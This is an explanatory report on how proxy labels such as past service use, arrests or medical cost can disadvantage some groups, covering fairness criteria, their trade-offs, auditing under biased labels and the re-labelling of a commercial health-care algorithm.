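# Correcting proxy objectives that systematically disadvantage some user groups

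## What a proxy objective is and how it can disadvantage a group

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what the designers of an automated system want. For example, a school district may use pupils' test scores as a proxy for how effective teachers are, a court may use arrest records as a proxy for who will commit another crime, and a hospital may use patients' bills as a proxy for how much care they need. The designers train or evaluate the system on the proxy and hope that it tracks their actual goal. If it does so closely for most people but loosely for some, the system can look accurate on average while understating what one group needs or wants.

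The *target* is what the designers want to know or promote, such as a person's need for care. The *proxy label* is the recorded value of the stand-in for one case in the training data, the past cases from which the system learns. Training adjusts a model to bring its predictions close to these labels, usually by making the average *loss* over all cases as small as possible. The loss is a formula that measures how far off each prediction is. The finished model gives each new case a numerical *score*, and the organisation selects the cases that score above a cut-off, the *threshold*. A *group* is any set of people whose treatment someone has reason to compare with that of others, for instance a set defined by race, sex, age, disability or income. Its *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the target is true.

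*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows the term "construct" from the social sciences for something that cannot be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Anyone who wants to measure a construct must infer it from something observable, and that inference rests on assumptions. For example, someone who uses income to measure socioeconomic status will place a wealthy artist with small earnings too low. Errors can also differ between groups, even for something as simple as height. When a person measures height with a ruler, the errors are mostly random and cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging a million reports still gives an overestimate for both sexes, and a larger one for men.

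The available data often shapes the choice of a proxy more than theory does. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, follow a company that sells car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who want a loan. Managers asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads. The teams agreed that a good lead was one a dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the teams used credit scores instead. Market research suggested that approval became likely above 500, and a score above 500 became the definition of quality. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, some of which straddled 500. The models did little better than chance at that threshold, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". Each proxy was a reasonable response to missing data.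 They found that such teams rarely formulate problems with ethical considerations explicitly in mind.

### A running example

Suppose a service wants to offer extra help to people with high need. It covers 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, and the base rate of high need is 50% in both groups. Nobody has measured need, so the service uses its records of past use and takes heavy use as the proxy label. In group A, 90% of the people with high need have been heavy users, compared with only 50% in group B, perhaps because the office is far from where group B lives or the staff do not speak group B's language. Nobody without high need is a heavy user.

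| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| High need (target) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Heavy past use (proxy label) | 360 | 50 | 410 |
| Share of the group with the label | 45% | 25% | 41% |
| High need but no label | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Suppose the service now uses a model that predicts the label without error. It selects 410 people, all of whom have high need, but it finds 90% of the people with high need in A and only 50% in B. The other 90 people with high need go without help, and 50 of them are in B, which makes up a fifth of the population. Among the people the model does not select, one in eleven in A has high need, compared with one in three in B. A manager who treated the model's output as a measure of need would estimate B's base rate at 25%, half the true figure. Better engineering cannot fix this, because the model already predicts the label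 perfectly.

### The label records less for one group

The running example is a pure case of *label bias*, a gap between proxy label and target that differs in size or direction between groups. Ordinary testing does not reveal it, because engineers usually test a model on cases they held back from training, and the labels on those cases come from the same source. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process has mislabelled both sets, nobody can tell when the model is wrong. Fairness checks that rely on these labels have the same flaw. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary firm that trains a hiring model on performance reviews and then uses other performance reviews to check that it treats groups alike. If managers mark some groups down unfairly, the model can still pass. In the running example, the model finds 100% of the *labelled*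 people in both groups, so a check of that rate shows no difference between them. Fawkes and colleagues judged that 69% of 14 standard datasets in fairness research have a proxy-label problem, so much of the field's own evidence rests on such labels.

A label may also cover more than the outcome it is meant to measure. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to detect fraudulent welfare claims, but the label it used was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors fell unevenly by age and disability, among other attributes. Such a label will make people who make more honest mistakes on a form look more likely to commit fraud.

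A proxy can also be biased in an unexpected direction. Courts in the United States use models that predict rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and there is ample evidence that police arrest members of racial minorities more readily for drug and traffic offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. After the researchers accounted for differences between states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders. Lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders explained most of that difference. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into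 less serious violence against Black victims, and that residents with a history of bad policing may cooperate less. Their data leave out unreported crimes, so this view is partial. A designer who adjusted arrest labels by assuming the same direction of bias for every offence would make some labels less accurate.

Correcting label bias requires a different label or an *audit sample*, a set of cases in which someone has measured the target itself or something much closer to it. Collecting more data with the same kind of label does not correct the bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles, and she improves it by adding more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He also adds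 more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones. In the running example, another thousand members of group B would again carry the label a quarter of the time.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of biased training labels. In seven datasets, they changed varying shares of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, then tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. On chest X-rays, the gap between men and women in the share of real cases found rose from 1 percentage point to 9 when they flipped a fifth of these labels, and to 48 when they flipped all of them. On census data, where the model predicted high incomes, the corresponding gap rose from 8 points to 21 and then 55. On a dataset about reoffending,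 it hardly changed. The test labels retain any bias in the original datasets, so these figures measure only the effect of the added bias.

### The group is a small share of the data

Even if the service measures need correctly, group B can still be disadvantaged, because 800 of the 1,000 people in the average belong to group A. Suppose the training procedure chooses between a model that errs on 5% of A and 20% of B and another that errs on 8% of A and 10% of B. Their overall error rates are 8% and 8.4%, so the procedure picks the first model, which errs twice as often on B as the second.

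Having few examples of a group also makes a model's predictions for that group depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures that researchers long used to train image classifiers. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures such as those of bridegrooms from India or Pakistan.

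The corrections are to collect more cases from the small group, to make its cases count for more in the loss (*reweighting*), or to train for the result of the worst-served group instead of the average (a *worst-group objective*). How much they help depends on whether the groups differ in ways that matter to the prediction. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap widened significantly in only two of eight comparisons, probably because the same patterns often hold in both groups, so a model fitted to one works tolerably for the other. They also found that when a fifth of the group's labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, although most of those differences were within the variation between runs. Reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels either, since counting every member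 of B four times leaves the share of B with the label at 25%.

### One objective averages groups that differ

Even when the labels are accurate and plentiful, using a single answer for everyone can disadvantage a group. Suppose group A makes up 80% of a service's users and wants ten reminders a year, while group B makes up the rest and wants none. The single number with the smallest average squared error is eight, which is two away from what A wants and eight away from what B wants. If the groups were equal in size, the number would be five, which would suit neither. A similar problem arises when developers train language models on the pooled preferences of many people.

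A measurement can also disadvantage a group when it means different things in different groups. Doctors use a blood test called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that its levels vary in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. They conclude that a single model for predicting diabetes complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the data includes equal numbers of people from each group.

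The correction for the blood test is a more flexible model, or one with separate parts for separate groups. The reminders can be corrected by letting the answer vary from person to person. When the system must make one choice for everyone, as with a public notice, no model removes the conflict, and someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

### The inputs say less about the group

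If the service has a lot of data on members of A and almost none on members of B, the model's best estimate for each person in B is the base rate, 50%. It then selects nobody from B if the threshold is 60% and everybody if the threshold is 40%. The average score for B is correct in both cases, but it is of no use to the people in the group.

Credit scoring is a real example. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million American consumers to mortgage and demographic records to test how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. The chance that the score ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting narrowed this difference much. About half of it came from what the credit files contained,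 such as few loans or a short history. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups cut the differences in approval rates by up to half.

The correction is to add variables or measure the existing ones more carefully. Random error in the inputs, called *feature noise*, has the same consequence in theory. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows for linear models that neither more data nor a group-specific classifier removes the resulting gap. It suggests measuring the inputs repeatedly to estimate the error.

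Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to tell apart the faults that remain once the labels are sound. They split the difference in average error between two groups into three parts:

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the given inputs. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error of a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance is the error due to chance in which cases were in the training data. More informative inputs reduce noise, a more flexible model reduces bias, and more cases reduce variance. The parts can be positive or negative and can cancel, so two groups with equal error rates may have different sources of error. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a designer without new information can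 close the gap only by moving away from the best available predictions. Their analysis leaves out biased labels. In the running example, all three parts are zero because the model makes no errors when measured against the label.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on fairness also use "proxy" for a feature that stands in for group membership, as a postcode can stand in for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) covers this kind of proxy and explicitly excludes the other kind, in which a parole board predicts reconviction because it cannot observe reoffending. A proxy label replaces the target, which is what the model ought to predict, while a proxy feature is an input that replaces an attribute the model ought not to use. Elsewhere in this report, "proxy" alone always refers to a stand-in for the target.

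The two interact. Suppose the service's model has data on who has high need but not on who has been a heavy user. If its inputs also reveal the group, perhaps through an address, then a person with high need scores 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, and a threshold of 0.6 excludes everyone in B. If nothing in the inputs separates the groups, everyone with high need gets the same score, 410/500 or 0.82, so high-need people in B pass the threshold too. The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues fit this pattern. Flipped labels did the most harm where the other features revealed group membership almost perfectly, and had no significant effect in the two datasets where those features revealed it least. In a simulation of lending with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that withholding the group attribute reduced the bias. Every other fairness constraint (a limit on some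 measured gap between groups) failed because it relied on the biased label.

Both results depend on inputs that reveal the target but not the group, which is rare. Tschantz notes that learning algorithms can usually infer a hidden attribute from the others. And if past use is one of the inputs, as it would be in most real services, the model can reproduce the label exactly and pass over half of the people in need in group B, even without any information about who belongs to that group.

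## Ways to measure the disadvantage, and what each can miss

In the running example, the service's model finds 90% of the people with high need in group A but only 50% of those in group B. It also selects 45% of everyone in A but only 25% of everyone in B. A critic could cite either gap, and a defender could reply that everyone the model selects has high need, whichever group they belong to. Researchers have turned arguments like these into formal criteria, and a system that meets one often fails another.

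### Four criteria

An auditor can compute most of the criteria by counting. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people with the target whom the system selects, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the target whom it selects. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of selected people who have the target. In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a person with the target and 0 for anyone else, S is the score, and P is a probability or share.

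| Criterion | Formula | Complaint when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(selected given A) = P(selected given B) | "Fewer of us get the help." |
| Equal opportunity | P(selected given Y = 1, A) = P(selected given Y = 1, B) | "Those of us who need help are less likely to get it." |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and P(selected given Y = 0, A) = P(selected given Y = 0, B) | "The system gets more of us wrong." |
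| Calibration by group | P(Y = 1 given S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, B) for every score s | "The same score means something else for us." |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity had two serious flaws. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and the same percentage of unqualified applicants from the other, which can easily happen when it has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor if base rates differ between the groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want or be required to take people from each group in equal proportion, but hard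 to justify for predicting crime.

Equal opportunity suits systems that distribute a benefit. For loans, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but requires nothing for people who would default. When a system selects people for a penalty, the false positive rate matters more, because it measures how often the system penalises people who did nothing to deserve it.

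Calibration, which means that a given score goes with the same risk in every group, matters most to whoever uses the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if the same score goes with different risks in two groups, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score, so a judge who took the score at face value would treat women too harshly.

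Measured against need, the service's model fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points and equal opportunity by 40. Its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The model scores everyone 1 or 0, and it fails calibration at 0 because high need is more common among the people it does not select in B than in A. Its positive predictive value is 100% in both groups, so an auditor who examined only the selected people would find nothing wrong.

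A calibrated score can also be used to discriminate deliberately. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank scores people by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated by race, and it can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay.

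### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating from COMPAS as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ and high-risk ratings are equally likely to be right for both groups, the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both must differ between the groups.

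To see why, take a group of n people with base rate p. The system correctly selects n × p × TPR of them. For every correct selection, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the n × (1 − p) people without the target gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, the system selects 40 of the 50 people with the target and 10 of the 50 without it, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it selects 16 of the 20 people with the target and 4 of the 80 without it, a false positive rate of 5%.

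Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They require that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of having the target in each group, that people with the target have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. Call these two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

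p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (a − b)

If the base rates differ, a − b must be 1. Everyone with the target then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider scores that have the same distribution in both groups, so that selection rates are equal at every threshold. Such scores have the same average in both groups, so they can be calibrated in both only if the base rates are equal. If the base rates differ and the scores satisfy equalized odds at every threshold, the scores contain no information about the target.

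Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair. As long as the groups' data differ at all, the system fails some criterion that isn't on the list. They count any difference in the data as a possible source of unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to, so the theorem doesn't show that every system harms someone.

### What a designer can give up

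The criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups, prediction is imperfect, and someone wants all the rates to be exactly equal. The designer usually can't change the first two conditions, although better data can make prediction more accurate. If the base rates are equal, the criteria can all hold together, but they don't always. A useless score that gives everyone the base rate would satisfy them all.

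That leaves the third premise. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the designer can let any one of the three rates differ between the groups. Each cell lists the value for the group with the higher base rate first.

| Rate allowed to differ | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% |
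| Positive predictive value | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |

Letting the true positive rates differ has a serious drawback here, because the system now misses four out of five people in the first group who have the target outcome. Chouldechova found a milder version of this problem with COMPAS. The tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend to equalise false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive values equal. She suggests that letting the positive predictive values differ may be better, at least in some cases.

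The designer can also accept small gaps in all three rates. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to satisfying their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that accepting small gaps leaves many usable models in practice, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. In their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, many models satisfied all three requirements within a small margin of error, even when base rates differed moderately. More models could qualify when the organisation had fewer places to fill.

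The formula shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, and the first group's PPV and TPR are both 80%. If the second group's PPV is 76% and its TPR is 80%, the false positive rates are 20% and 17%, and every gap is below five points. If the second group's base rate is 0.2 instead, letting its PPV and TPR each differ from the first group's by up to five points still leaves a gap of at least 13 points in false positive rates. Whether the impossibility result matters therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are, how accurate the system is and how large a gap people will tolerate.

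### Infra-marginality

Error rates can differ between groups even when the base rates are equal and the system applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose half the people in group A each have a 90% chance of high need and the other half a 10% chance, while everyone in group B has a 50% chance. The scores equal these chances, and the service selects everyone above 40%. In A, it selects only the 90% half, which gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. In B, it selects everyone, so both rates are 100%.

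Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a decision maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they vary with how risk is distributed within each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the problem with diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race in a sample of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans.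 Some Asian Americans with a relatively high risk would then miss a test, and some White Americans would have a test that wasn't worthwhile. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when there are enough places for everyone and people agree on the benefits and drawbacks, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates for almost every possible distribution of risk.

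Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates makes the decision maker bear the consequences of poor predictions, which gives them a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate need not come from poor data. They built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward County records. It ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving them all the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. A court using those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain mostly by chance rather than by risk.

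This is a good argument against making error rates the only design goal, but the gaps can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a longer sentence to anyone with a high-risk rating. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and the rates are 40% and 20%, such people in the first group serve 2.4 months more on average, whatever caused the difference in rates. Criminal records also explain only part of the gap in COMPAS ratings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

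The size of the problem also depends on how accurately the system predicts. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, greater accuracy for a group reduces its infra-marginality. In the example above, better data on group B would help the system separate people with high need from the rest, and group B's error rates would move towards group A's.

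The objection also assumes that the scores measure the risk of the target. If the label is biased, a single threshold can hold two groups to different standards, as in the earlier case where a threshold of 0.6 excluded everyone in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that biased labels distort risk scores and that the problem has no easy solution. Their argument is therefore much stronger for diabetes, which a blood test can confirm, than for reoffending, which courts know about only through arrests and convictions. A gap in error rates is a good reason to check the labels and the data, but it doesn't prove that a system applies different standards to different groups.

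### When the audit uses the proxy label

So far, the auditor has known who has high need, but in practice auditors often have only the proxy label. Suppose the service builds a second model that detects high need perfectly, and an auditor compares both models using records of heavy use. Each table cell lists group A first.

| | Model that predicts heavy use perfectly | Model that detects high need perfectly |
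|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 45% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| TPR, measured on the label | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| FPR, measured on the label | 0% / 0% | 9% / 33% |
| PPV, measured on the label | 100% / 100% | 90% / 50% |
| TPR, measured on need | 90% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| FPR, measured on need | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PPV, measured on need | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

In group A, 440 people have no label, and 40 of them have high need. The second model correctly selects those 40, but the auditor counts them as mistakes, which gives a false positive rate of 40/440, or 9%. In group B, the false positive rate is 50/150, or 33%, for the same reason. An auditor who required equalized odds would reject this model, which makes no errors, and approve the one that misses half the people in need in group B. Calibration checks have the same weakness, since a health-care score can be calibrated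 on cost but not on health.

Demographic parity gives the right answer here because it doesn't use the label and the base rates happen to be equal. If the base rates differed, the perfect detector would fail that test too.

The table also shows the correct true positive rate for the second model. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the measured rate is correct under two conditions. Nobody without the target can have the label, and among people in the same group who have the target, the chance of having the label must be unrelated to whether the model selects them. Recording can therefore depend on need and group, but on nothing else that influences the model. The labelled people are then effectively a random sample of everyone in the group with the target. If a model finds 80% of the people with high need in B, it will find about 40 of the 50 with a label, so the auditor will measure about 80%.

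The model that predicts heavy use breaks the second condition completely, because it selects exactly the people with a label. Many real systems probably break it partly. If living far from the office reduces recorded use, and the model has past use or address among its inputs, it will often miss the same people the records miss. Auditing equal opportunity on proxy labels is safer than auditing equalized odds, but only if the auditor has reason to believe that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the records.

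### Testing how much the conclusion depends on the label

When the auditor has an estimate of how many cases the labels miss, but doesn't know which ones, a *sensitivity analysis* can show what range of results is possible. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived such ranges for labels that miss some true cases but contain no false ones. Suppose N people have no label, the system selects F of them, and h of the N actually have the target. The true false positive rate is lowest if the system selected all h of these hidden cases, and highest if it selected none:

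(F − h)/(N − h) ≤ true FPR ≤ F/(N − h)

In group B, the perfect detector of need has F = 50, N = 150 and h = 50, so its actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. In A, the range is 0% to 10%, so the auditor can't tell whether the model treats the groups equally. For the model that predicts heavy use, the same knowledge is enough to calculate the true positive rate in B. That model selects nobody without a label, so it must have missed all 50 hidden cases, and the rate is exactly 50%.

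The researchers applied this method to COMPAS, where the label is rearrest and the target is reoffending. They tested whether the tool's unequal error rates merely reflect different base rates, as some people infer from the impossibility results. They supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as the records showed for Black defendants, and that the police had missed the additional reoffenders, who made up 12% of white defendants. The gaps in error rates grew under most assumptions about which white defendants these were. For example, if they mostly had low scores, COMPAS missed even more white reoffenders than the records show.

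The evidence that COMPAS was calibrated by race is fragile. Unrecorded reoffending by 20 white defendants, all with a score of eight, would be enough to make the tool fail a standard statistical test of calibration. If the number of such defendants at any one score were limited, it would take 30.

A label can also make a model look biased when it isn't. Researchers trained a model on sentencing records from Pennsylvania, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The apparent bias could disappear entirely if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest. In that case, correcting the model would introduce a bias.

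For simplicity, the researchers assumed in these calculations that the records for Black defendants were complete, and they measured hidden offending among white defendants relative to those records. For robbery and assault, the bias may run the other way, so an auditor should also test the opposite assumption, that the records for white defendants are complete.

Fawkes and colleagues extended this approach to more kinds of error and more measures of fairness. The auditor draws a diagram of which factors influence the label and sets a maximum error, such as 5% of labels being wrong. A program then searches for the smallest and largest gaps between groups that fit both the data and these assumptions. The method covers biased labels and two other problems. One is missing data on some people, as when a bank knows about repayment only for applicants it accepted. The other is an organisation's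 influence on the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Each of the 14 standard datasets they examined had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three.

On these datasets, they trained three types of model to satisfy various criteria and then calculated how large the true gaps could be:

- Demographic parity was the most robust criterion overall.
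- Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates were less robust, and equalized odds was less robust than either because it depends on the larger of the two gaps.
- Equal predictive values were the most fragile on average, although the order varied between datasets.

In one case, a model was trained to satisfy equalized odds on census data. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true gap between groups could be the maximum possible, so the audit established nothing about its size.

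These are worst cases, and the true gap may be much smaller. Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it ignores the outcome, but that also means it can't show whether the people selected are the ones in need, so its robustness doesn't make it the best criterion. Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, sometimes to a single number, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption gives a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which most affects the result.

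An audit sample can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. If the service assessed the need of 100 randomly chosen unlabeled people from each group, it would find about 9 with high need in A and 33 in B.

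## Choosing a better target to predict

If an audit sample shows that the service's label is far from need, the most direct correction is to predict something closer to need instead of heavy use. Suppose a yearly questionnaire identifies 90% of the people with high need in group A and 80% in group B, and nobody without high need. A model that predicts the questionnaire's result perfectly finds 360 people in A and 80 in B. Changing only the label reduces the gap in true positive rates from 40 percentage points to 10, and the number of people with high need who go without help from 90 to 60.

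### The health-cost study

The best-known case of this correction comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used health-care algorithms, using data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year, without race, and predicted their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider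 those above the 55th.

The scores were calibrated on cost but not on illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average cost in the following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

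The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Comparing average spending would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average, at $8,442 against $7,540 for White patients. As in the running example, predicting the label more accurately would not have helped.

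### The same model with three labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in their labels. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers held back a third of the data to test them. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. The last three columns give these patients' share of the total for all patients.

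| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Moving from the first label to the third nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. The group's share of all costs falls from 16.5% to 12.1%, and its share of chronic conditions rises from 10.5% to 14.8%. Whether the change makes the model less accurate therefore depends on what the programme is for. There is a good case for the middle label, avoidable cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore closer than total cost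 to what a programme can change.

The study's most quoted figure, which is larger than any of these, is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated it differently, without training a new model. They started with the patients above the 97th percentile of the original algorithm's scores, 17.7% of whom were Black. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when an algorithm assigns a score. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the bias was. A hospital that retrained the algorithm on a different label could get 26.7%.

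### What happened to these algorithms

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the data, inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

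This was an experiment, and it's unclear whether hospitals ever received the revised version. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost", as Government Technology reported, but nobody had disputed that. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that developed the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Its statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, argued that the cost model was only one of many elements and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

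The study's data weaken that defence because they show that doctors corrected very little of the label's error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

Milliman, a consulting firm that sells competing models, responded to the findings by testing two of its models that rely on diagnoses. It found no indication of racial bias by the same definition, though it has an interest in the result. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of international guidelines, recommends that publishers of health datasets flag proxy labels, such as cost used as a stand-in for need.

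*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar change of label in heart medicine. An early calculator, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted only coronary heart disease. It left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans, so doctors who used it to measure general heart risk could underestimate the risk for Black patients. The American Heart Association's recent PREVENT equations include heart failure.

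### When an extra input makes the score worse

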